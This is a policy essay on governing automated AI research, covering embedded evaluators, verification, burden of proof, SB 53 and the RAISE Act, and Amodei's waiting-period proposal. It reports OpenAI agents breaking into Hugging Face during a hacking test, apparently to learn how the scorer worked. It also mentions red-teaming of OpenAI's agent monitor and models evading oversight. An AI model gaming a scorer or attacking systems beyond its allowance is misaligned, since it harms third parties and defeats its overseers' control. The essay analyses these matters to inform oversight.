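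These assignments are useful, but none measures how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, so OpenAI remains the only judge of whether it is close to the fivefold speed-up in its own framework. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices either.

The rules on talking to staff are also restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to speak to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.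 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. This matters especially for research automation, because Anthropic drew on Slack messages when it built its automation index. An assessor at OpenAI producing a comparable figure would lack one of the main sources.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He isn't neutral, but the terms of the agreements support him, because four short projects with restricted interviews give assessors far less access than an employee has.

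Outsiders with limited access can still get results. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's October summary. Their question was precise enough to answer by running tests. Whether research is accelerating is a much broader question that takes data from many parts of the company over a long period to answer.

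### What readers lose when companies redact

Evaluators and developers have argued most over trade secrets. Reuters found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

One benefit of allowing redactions is that a company will show an evaluator much more than it would if everything it showed were to become public. METR probably learned more about Anthropic under an agreement that allowed redactions than it would have under one that forbade them.

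The evaluator depends on the company for data, and readers depend on the evaluator for a fair account of it, so readers have to trust two groups they can't check. In METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, some information was missing even before the redactions, so publishing the study in full would not have supplied it. The interviews left out particularly sensitive subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information, according to thezvi.

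METR accepted similar conditions for its first Frontier Risk Report. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how METR wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which could then approve the non-public evidence that METR published. This makes the right to challenge redactions important in METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic. METR can use it to tell readers that a redaction hides something important, without revealing what that is.

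A company could reduce the damage further by letting a second, independent team see the same unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees. The company would give up little secrecy, and outsiders could see whether the conclusion depended on one group's judgment. thezvi wants Congress to read the full METR report, and to subpoena it if necessary. Lawmakers could then question the reasoning, but the public would still have to trust them.

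Each additional outsider with access is a security risk, though. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator who holds a frontier developer's research data will attract better-equipped attackers, so evaluators must be better protected if access is widened.

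### Verification between states

A court can order a company in its own country to open its files. The United States and China have no such power over each other's companies, so an agreement between them would have to depend on evidence each side could check for itself.

The last step of Amodei's plan is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously. In a follow-up essay, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then reach powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than this implies and that the worry is manageable.

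A rival state could confirm the same things as any other outsider, in roughly the same order. It could estimate the number of large data centres from satellite images and electricity use, and make a partial estimate of the number of chips from trade records. To check how a company used its computing power, it would need on-site inspectors or measuring devices that both sides trusted. To check the share of research led by AI, or the acceleration factor, it would need something like METR's access to code, unreleased models and staff. Anthropic restricts what even METR can see or publish, and would be unlikely to offer more to a rival state's officials.

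A treaty that took effect when AI doubled the pace of progress would be almost impossible to verify, so each side would have to take the other's word. A limit on chips would be much easier to check.

Amodei also supports three American bills on chips, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. This would help the United States track its own chips abroad, but it wouldn't help count the chips China makes for itself or give China a way to check on American companies.

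Even a perfect count of chips would miss improvements in algorithms, which could be large. Suppose both countries froze their stock of AI chips, and each could confirm that the other had done so. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows about 11-fold a year. With no new chips, it would grow only 3-fold, through better algorithms. But if AI then doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, it would grow 9-fold a year. Every inspection would confirm that both countries were keeping the agreement, even though code changes that no inspector had seen had cancelled most of the slowdown.

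## Whether to act before harm is proven

Outsiders can't confirm much of what happens inside AI companies, so governments have to decide on rules for automated research without proof that it is safe or that it will cause a disaster. Much therefore depends on whether critics must show that the research is dangerous, in which case companies carry on until somebody does, or companies must show that it is safe before they proceed.

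### The case for acting early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, he cites a British commission on the motor car in the 1900s that thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads. Nobody could then have predicted the larger effects confidently enough to justify restricting cars.

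METR has had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that AI research may already be getting harder to change. A company that has hired, budgeted and written most of its code assuming it will have agents would find it much harder to give them up than one that had just started using them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about the risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Countries at the Bletchley AI summit commissioned the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The law firm Wiggin notes that recommending particular policies was outside the report's scope, so people on either side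 can cite it.

Faster research makes this dilemma worse, because studies of risk take as long as before. Anthropic was still unsure about its models' biological risks after nine months. If research moved twice as fast, those nine months would bring eighteen months of progress at the old pace.

A demand for proof also favours whoever wants to continue, especially when they hold the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and points to Anthropic's redactions of METR's study. The missing evidence is a fair reason for doubt, but also a reason to shift the burden of proof, since a company shouldn't benefit from withholding evidence.

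Conitzer would put the burden on the companies to show that recursive self-improvement is safe. He argues that nobody understands what it would lead to, so nobody can say it is safe. It might stall, or it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers. It might also produce AI that builds and runs its own factories, or AI that thinks in ways people can't follow, leaving them unable to give it useful feedback. Better cybersecurity would help in some of these cases and do almost nothing in others.

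However, "proof" is too blunt a standard for either side, because some measures cost far more than others. In the simplest case, an early measure is worth taking if

*p* > *C* / *L*

where *C* is what the measure costs, *L* is the loss it is meant to prevent, and *p* is the chance that it will prevent that loss.

Financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1 percent of revenue on average, which would be under $50 million for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year. An AI audit that cost $50 million would be worth having if it had a better than 0.5 percent chance of preventing a $10 billion loss. A halt that cost $25 billion would not be worth it even if it were certain to prevent that loss, but it would be if it had a better than 2.5 percent chance of preventing a $1 trillion loss.

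An audit of AI research would probably cost more than a financial one, and nobody knows *p*, the probability of harm. The formula is also of little use when the loss, *L*, is human extinction, because a large enough *L* justifies almost any measure at almost any probability. But for more ordinary losses, it shows why a government needs much less evidence to require reports than to stop research.

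Collingridge reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thought that people who can't foresee a technology's effects should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A reporting rule is easy to correct because a legislature can stop requiring a useless figure the next year. A halt is harder to correct because the lost time can't be recovered, but people also can't regain control of a system they can no longer stop.

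### The case for waiting

The commission that worried about dust also illustrates the case against early rules, which is that they may target the wrong problem. If it had written strict laws for cars, those laws would have dealt mainly with dust.

The same could easily happen with AI research. Suppose that in early 2025 a legislature had decided to halt any company where AI wrote more than half the code. Anthropic would have had to stop by May 2026, because Claude was writing most of its code. Yet METR agreed that even the models Anthropic had that July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The rule would have been precise and easy to check, but it would have measured how much code AI wrote rather than how much danger it posed.

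A poor rule can also do harm. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warns that rules aimed at the wrong danger could inhibit innovation and even block discoveries that would make AI safer. He thinks the more important harm may be that people concentrate on minor routes to disaster and overlook the major ones. His title refers to what an AI system would want, which matters less when a company directs the research for its own reasons, but his warning about misplaced attention still applies.

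In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith similarly says he has grown increasingly sceptical that the debate over self-improvement is the right one to have. He has also written that AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion in 2027. If so, a government might do better to focus regulation more on what models can do, such as breaking into computer systems or designing pathogens, than on how companies built them.

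Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, has made the most developed argument for restraint by governments. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the state responding to the public's impulses. In his February 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, he opposed imposing safety and security standards on frontier developers at that time. He doubted that officials could design even one well, and thought that trying would probably make safety practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them.

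But he didn't want governments to take the companies' word for everything. He compared AI developers to a retailer that had to publish its accounts but had no auditor, so readers had no reason to believe the numbers. He wanted private expert bodies, overseen by the federal government, to check whether developers kept their own safety promises. He also listed ways this could fail, such as the industry capturing its auditors or the checks becoming a formality.

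Ball's February argument is in tension with his own mild scenario for automated research, in which noticeably better models arrive every one or two months, rather than every three or four as before. A government that waited for better evidence would have to notice a problem, agree on a response and pass a law while several new generations of models came out, so it might not have enough time left to use that evidence.

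Forecasts can't settle how much time there is. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, said in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something". Naam estimated in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and added that he could be wrong. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid an expensive rule based on one forecast, and an equally good reason not to assume that a slow forecast is right.

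### Weak and strong recursion

Ball returned to the subject in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic came out. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, his employer. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the question, but his argument deserves an answer on its merits.

He agrees with most of his opponents that letting AI control the development of its successors, with little or no practical human oversight, would be a bad idea however useful it was. He wants people to remain in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and he supports laws around the world to ensure this. He complains that the public debate has moved from this fairly narrow danger to the much broader practice of using AI to improve AI.

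Ball calls the broader practice *weak recursion*, which happens whenever a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails and machinery for building more railways. Programmers have used software to write software since the first compilers in the 1950s. By this definition, every precursor step is weak recursion, and a ban on weak recursion would reach far beyond the frontier companies.

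*Strong recursion* happens when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its own successor without people. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even humans haven't done it, since each generation passes on its knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children. He takes the possibility seriously, and strong recursion is the only kind he wants to prohibit.

Ball then applies the distinction to METR's study of Anthropic. The doubled pace that METR found applies to *well-specified* tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specified them, working towards goals set by human executives. He therefore sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI, and almost none of strong recursion. Anthropic's automation index supports his view, since none of the company's research rated as fully automated.

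Ball also emphasises money. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but companies also use computing power to run their models, and this use has grown enormously. AI agents need it to write code, design experiments and produce training data. In his view, this makes the process look like ordinary growth, limited by what companies can pay. He is right about the cost, but this doesn't show that AI isn't speeding up research, because a company would automate research by paying to run more agents.

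He doesn't think weak recursion is harmless. It could bring a faster rise in AI's abilities over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, including abilities that could do large-scale damage in cryptography, biology and chemistry. For this reason he would require the largest companies to

- embed outside evaluators in their development teams;
- disclose worrying cases of misalignment or loss of control, including those that did no damage;
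- maintain rigorous cybersecurity;
- publish their safety practices and let auditors check that they follow them.

Ball stops short of proposing a ban because he thinks each of these dangers comes with a benefit. AI that is better at chemistry and biology could find new materials and medicines. The holes AI finds in software already exist, and hostile governments may know about some of them. Developers also rely on AI to watch their agents, defend their networks and study how models work, so banning weak recursion could make AI more dangerous.

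He compares the fear of self-improvement to the environmental movement, and says part of that movement went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use and growth in general. The comparison is unfair to people who want to limit only the fastest or least supervised research, but it is a reasonable warning about loosely worded laws. For example, a ban on "AI that improves AI" could cover an automated bug fix.

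### How small steps could cross the line

Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful, and he is probably right that Anthropic's research still involves only the weak kind. But weak recursion could become strong without anyone deciding that it should.

Suppose a research team asks AI to propose experiments and then chooses among them. After a few months, AI also ranks the proposals, and the team nearly always picks the top one. To save time, the team lets AI run the top proposal straight away and reads a summary afterwards. Later, a second AI system reads the summaries and passes only the unusual ones to the team. Each change is a small, sensible extension of the one before. By the end, AI plans and carries out the research, although a person can still say no.

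Human control can also weaken when nobody changes the rules. Suppose a researcher spends eight hours a day reviewing an AI's proposals and receives ten a day, which allows 48 minutes for each. If the number of proposals doubles every three months, after a year the researcher will receive 160 a day and have three minutes for each, though the company could still truthfully say that a person approves every experiment.

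Companies can avoid this by having AI do the first round of checking, as Anthropic does with its agents' transcripts, but then people see only what the AI passes on.

Conitzer doubts that people would often overrule the AI even when they did look. His example is a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled someone "high-risk". If experienced judges hesitate to go against a simple program in a familiar kind of case, researchers are unlikely to object when a superhuman system argues for an even more capable successor.

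thezvi agrees in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that recursive self-improvement won't begin at one fixed moment and that people would probably lose the ability to change course gradually. He still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. There is no contradiction in this. Nobody becomes an adult overnight, but the law picks a birthday, and Conitzer likewise notes that people could create a sharp decision about self-improvement by defining a red line. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, is trying to separate routine AI development from the real thing and to work out which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

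The argument from small steps therefore doesn't refute Ball's distinction, but it creates a problem for a rule that prohibits only strong recursion. If that rule takes effect only when people leave the process, it may never apply, because they may never formally leave. Ball's phrase, control "in actual fact", suggests a better test. Besides running comprehension audits, an auditor could count how often staff reject or change what AI proposes. A company could also add deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

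Ball and his critics are closer than they may seem. He supports the audits and embedded evaluators that could detect a gradual shift towards strong recursion. But he doesn't propose a limit that would bind a company partway through that shift, when people still take part but catch fewer and fewer mistakes.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the program that scored the test worked.

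The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

This is good evidence against waiting for a self-improvement threshold before requiring any safeguards. OpenAI's agents caused harm even though the company had not declared that any model had reached its Critical level for self-improvement, so a rule that took effect only at that level would not have applied.

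But the attack is weak evidence about recursive self-improvement. The agents weren't designing a successor, and a similar accident could happen at a company whose research wasn't speeding up. Conitzer similarly considers the danger to cybersecurity undeniable after several hacking incidents, while the evidence that AI could build a much better successor on its own is less direct.

The attack also partly supports Salib's warning about overlooked dangers. Someone who watched only the pace of research at OpenAI would have had no reason to expect it. Broader monitoring of precursor steps might have done better, because Chan and colleagues' metrics also cover agents' permissions and misbehaviour, but someone would have had to read the record in time.

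Supporters of a reactive approach can point out that OpenAI did react and was rewriting its safety rules by August. Learning from accidents works well when the first accident is small enough to recover from, but nobody knows whether the first serious accident with automated research would be that small. Conitzer adds that leading models have failed in several new ways in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them. Faster research would give people less time to learn from one failure before the next generation of models arrived.

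### What AI researchers think

People who build these systems worry about automated research but disagree about setting a threshold for it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

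Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse by speeding up progress in general. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though many doubted that this would lead to explosive growth.

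The researchers were split on red lines, which the study defined as limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One former frontier researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger it stands for. Others thought companies' compliance would be very hard to verify.

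They also worried that a red line could apply too early and block useful work, or too late to help. One frontier researcher thought AI might reach almost any threshold chosen now without it being "that big of a deal", which would make the threshold look silly in hindsight.

According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, but in the detailed results only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it. These findings are compatible because someone can want companies to report more and also want fixed thresholds. The study is therefore better evidence of broad support for reporting than of a preference for reporting instead of limits.

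The participants' expectations also give a reason to want reports soon. Of the 20 who took a clear position, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while only four expected public release. If those ten are right, the public may never see the most important systems, and would not see any harm they cause until it spread outside the company.

These numbers aren't a representative poll of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. One researcher developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude helped sort people's positions. The interviews took place before Anthropic's pace appeared to double, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

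Researchers at frontier AI companies were generally more inclined than academics to see a clear path to automated research. They had watched progress from the inside, but enthusiasts are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics had reasons to be cautious, including decades of failed predictions about AI and a fear of looking like cranks.

### Who goes first

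Even a company that accepts the case for caution may fear that its rivals won't. *A machine without a Sabbath*, an opinion piece in The Times of Israel, says every voluntary pause faces the objection that whoever slows down first falls behind whoever doesn't. It compares a pause to the Sabbath, when closing for the day puts a shopkeeper at a disadvantage only if other shops stay open.

Conitzer models the problem as a simple game. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1, but each start also causes expected damage of *r* to each player. If both start and the risks add up, each player gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

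Starting therefore changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. When *r* is below 1, each player does better by starting. But when *r* is above one half, 1 − 2*r* is negative, so both would be better off if neither started. When *r* is between one half and 1, both are true, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

However, the risks may not add up. If self-improvement is either catastrophic or harmless regardless of who starts it, a second player starting adds no risk, and each player gets 1 − *r* when both start. The table shows both versions of the game at three levels of risk.

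| Expected damage, *r* | If the risks add up | If a second start adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain 1/2 each | Both start and gain 3/4 each |
| 3/4 | Both start and lose 1/2 each, a Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and gain 1/4 each |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either neither starts, or both start and lose 1/2 each |

In the bottom right case, each player's choice depends on what it expects from the other. If the other player holds back, starting is a mistake, because the damage of 3/2 is greater than the gain of 1. If the other player is going to start, the damage will happen anyway, and joining in at least brings the gain.

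Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. Neither would light one if living there alone, but if the other is going to light one anyway, the house is already at risk. It would be odd for both to end up lighting candles, unless they had always burned tiny ones safely and the shops then began to sell only large ones. AI companies may be in a similar position, since they are used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous work.

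In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by breaking an agreement even when it trusts the other player to comply, so the agreement needs penalties. In the candle game, a player that trusts the other has no reason to start, so reliable monitoring might be enough. But a rival can't easily observe research inside a company, and the players may not agree on which game they are in.

Conitzer's basic game gives a player no extra penalty for being left behind, which is what companies and governments say they fear most. Suppose a player that holds back while the other starts loses an additional 1. If *r* is 3/2 and the risks add up, a player whose rival starts now gets −2 by starting too and −2½ by holding back, so it does better to start. If the rival holds back, a player that starts still loses 1/2. The fear of falling behind is therefore a good reason to start only if the rival does.

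A company can't easily tell whether it is going first. It sees its own research speeding up but has to guess about everyone else's, so each company may believe it is only following the others. Requiring all of them to report the same figures would make that mistake less likely, and would slow them down much less than a halt.

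## Laws, waiting periods and other combined controls

Large AI companies already have to send governments some reports on catastrophic risks, but these don't cover how much of the companies' AI research is done by AI. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and two members of Congress proposed slowing the research itself.

### What current law reaches

California has the clearest rules on models that a company uses only internally. The state's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and handle the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. They must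 also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that experiments in recursive self-improvement count as internal use, so companies must report on them. This reading is sensible, but the law never mentions automated research. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes control. A company whose research had doubled in speed would have to tell the state only if its risk assessment linked the faster pace to a catastrophic risk.

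Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

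SB 53 contains a mild threshold control, because it legally binds a company to its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to halt at some level of capability and then carries on, the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, and the law doesn't let the state stop a training run. A committee of the California Assembly pointed out that the bill sets no particular standards, so a company can promise very little. A company can also change its promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

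The public learns less than the state does because the summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. Staff whose job is to manage these risks get special protection if they warn managers or officials about a serious danger. A researcher who only works alongside the agents doesn't get this special protection, but California's general whistleblower law still protects anyone who reports a violation.

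New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that is closer to California's law. The maximum penalty is the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must publish safety protocols. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it seems to cover models not yet available outside the company. It has sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure, but none on automated research. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new state office can write rules under the act, so New York might be able to ask for figures on automation without passing another law.

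The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that companies disclose their risk information to regulators under the EU act, whereas SB 53 makes them publish some of it. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider when they look for large-scale risks. But the act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that it keeps in-house. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market, but this power would be hard to use against a research programme in San Francisco.

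| Law | Models used only inside a company | Automated AI research | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered, with regular risk summaries for the state | Not named | Publish a framework, follow it, and report risks and incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently covered if a company develops or operates them in the state | No section on it | Publish safety protocols and report to the state |
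| EU AI Act and code of practice | Unclear until the company markets the model | Named in the voluntary code | Evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents |

President Trump and six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no penalty.

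### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei published that essay on 30 November, 20 days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold. He wants Congress to pass a law with five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
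- Every company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models in AI research.
- Capability thresholds would block training or use when safety had not kept up.

States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Amodei proposes a speed limit in the form of a waiting period, meant to separate routine uses of AI from full recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after a company trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities", nobody could use that model to make future frontier models more capable. The company could continue that research with its older models, and Diario TI reports that it could use the new one for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

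A waiting period is a promising way to combine a control with monitoring. It starts with an ordinary event, the completion of a better model, so officials wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that research had doubled in speed. Unlike a report, though, a waiting period always has a consequence.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

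Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety and security is too slow. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, though the count doesn't show how many were serious.

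The delay postpones one training run but lets staff continue their research with the best model they have. The 14-day rule keeps the newest model out of that research without postponing any training. Amodei describes both measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

### How much time a wait buys

A waiting period limits how soon one model can help to make another, but not how many models a company trains. Similarly, a minimum age for parents would limit the number of generations in a century without limiting the number of births.

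Suppose each model helps to build the next, and the company waits before using each new one. The number of generations in a year is then

365 / (days needed to build a model + days of waiting)

| Days needed to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

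If a model takes 120 days to build, a 60-day wait cuts the number of generations a year from three to two. If it takes a week, the same wait cuts the number from 52 to about five. The rule slows the fastest loops most, which fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods in a nuclear reactor. However quickly AI learned to build its successors, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait four. A 14-day wait would hardly limit the pace, since it would allow 26.

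The table makes the wait look more effective than it would be, because the company can keep working on the next model with the older one. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, it could do in *W*/*s* days the work that the older model does during a wait of *W* days. Each wait therefore costs the company only

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait costs 20 days and a 14-day wait costs less than five.

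Critics who want AI to slow down much more have used similar reasoning against the proposal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from losing control of its AI. If all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the rule would delay that loss by 84 days. He is right to call the assumption that progress would stop optimistic, because if the older model kept working, with the same speed-up of 1.5, the six waits would delay it by only 28 days.

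More detailed models also predict short delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect.

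These estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they aren't independent evidence, and Lifland emphasises how uncertain they are. He also assumes that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which a real law probably wouldn't achieve. But the numbers are small mainly because companies would carry on with a slightly older model, and that reason doesn't depend on the details of any forecast.

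The wait is too short by Amodei's own standard, since he argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If a 60-day wait adds 126 days, adding a year would take a wait of about six months, and probably longer, because the longer wait in Gould and Bostock's results adds less time per day of waiting than the shorter one. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the wait that far, so the agency's powers may matter more than the initial length of the wait.

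The wait is also meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took 78 days, so a 60-day wait would have ended before METR finished. Checking a single model for dangerous behaviour may take less time, but 14 days leaves little time to investigate a surprising result and no time to get a second opinion.

### Ways round the rule

A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the rule applied to any model that scored at least 5 points higher than its predecessor on a capability index. A company gaining 27 points a year, about twice Anthropic's old pace, would gain just over 2 points a month, so monthly updates would never trigger a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

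A harder problem is that the waiting period starts when training ends. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones, and a rule like Anthropic's would not cover that process at all, nor would it cover better scaffolds. A law could also cover unfinished models and major changes to scaffolds, but companies change scaffolds constantly, so regulators would need a quick way to let routine fixes through.

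The exemption for safety work is necessary, because otherwise the law would delay the research it is supposed to make time for. But safety research often makes models more capable. Claude agents have studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one, which is a real safety problem, but a good solution would also help any company train stronger models. A company could also describe debugging a training run as work on reliability.

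An embedded evaluator could check these descriptions against the agents' logs, though often both would be true. A stricter law could let the new model do safety research but keep the results out of the next training run until the waiting period ended. This would make mislabelling research much less rewarding, but it would also delay safety improvements that the next model might need.

Rivals not bound by a waiting period are a bigger problem for Anthropic than for Congress, because Anthropic can't make them wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A federal law would impose the same waiting period on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it would also have to stop them from buying early access to one another's new models.

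A federal law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. If a 60-day wait delayed American progress by four months and didn't slow China, it would use up at least a third of that lead. The United States could absorb that loss once. A wait long enough to gain a year would probably need China's agreement, and inspectors would find it extremely hard to verify compliance with a rule about which model did which research.

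### Human approval of research decisions

A waiting period gives people time but doesn't require them to decide anything. The National Law Review suggests that companies should have to document a person's approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. A named senior employee would answer for each highly autonomous system and have the authority to pause it. Financial firms already name supervisors for their automated trading systems, so there is some precedent. A model that can rewrite its own code would need much more supervision than one that drafts emails.

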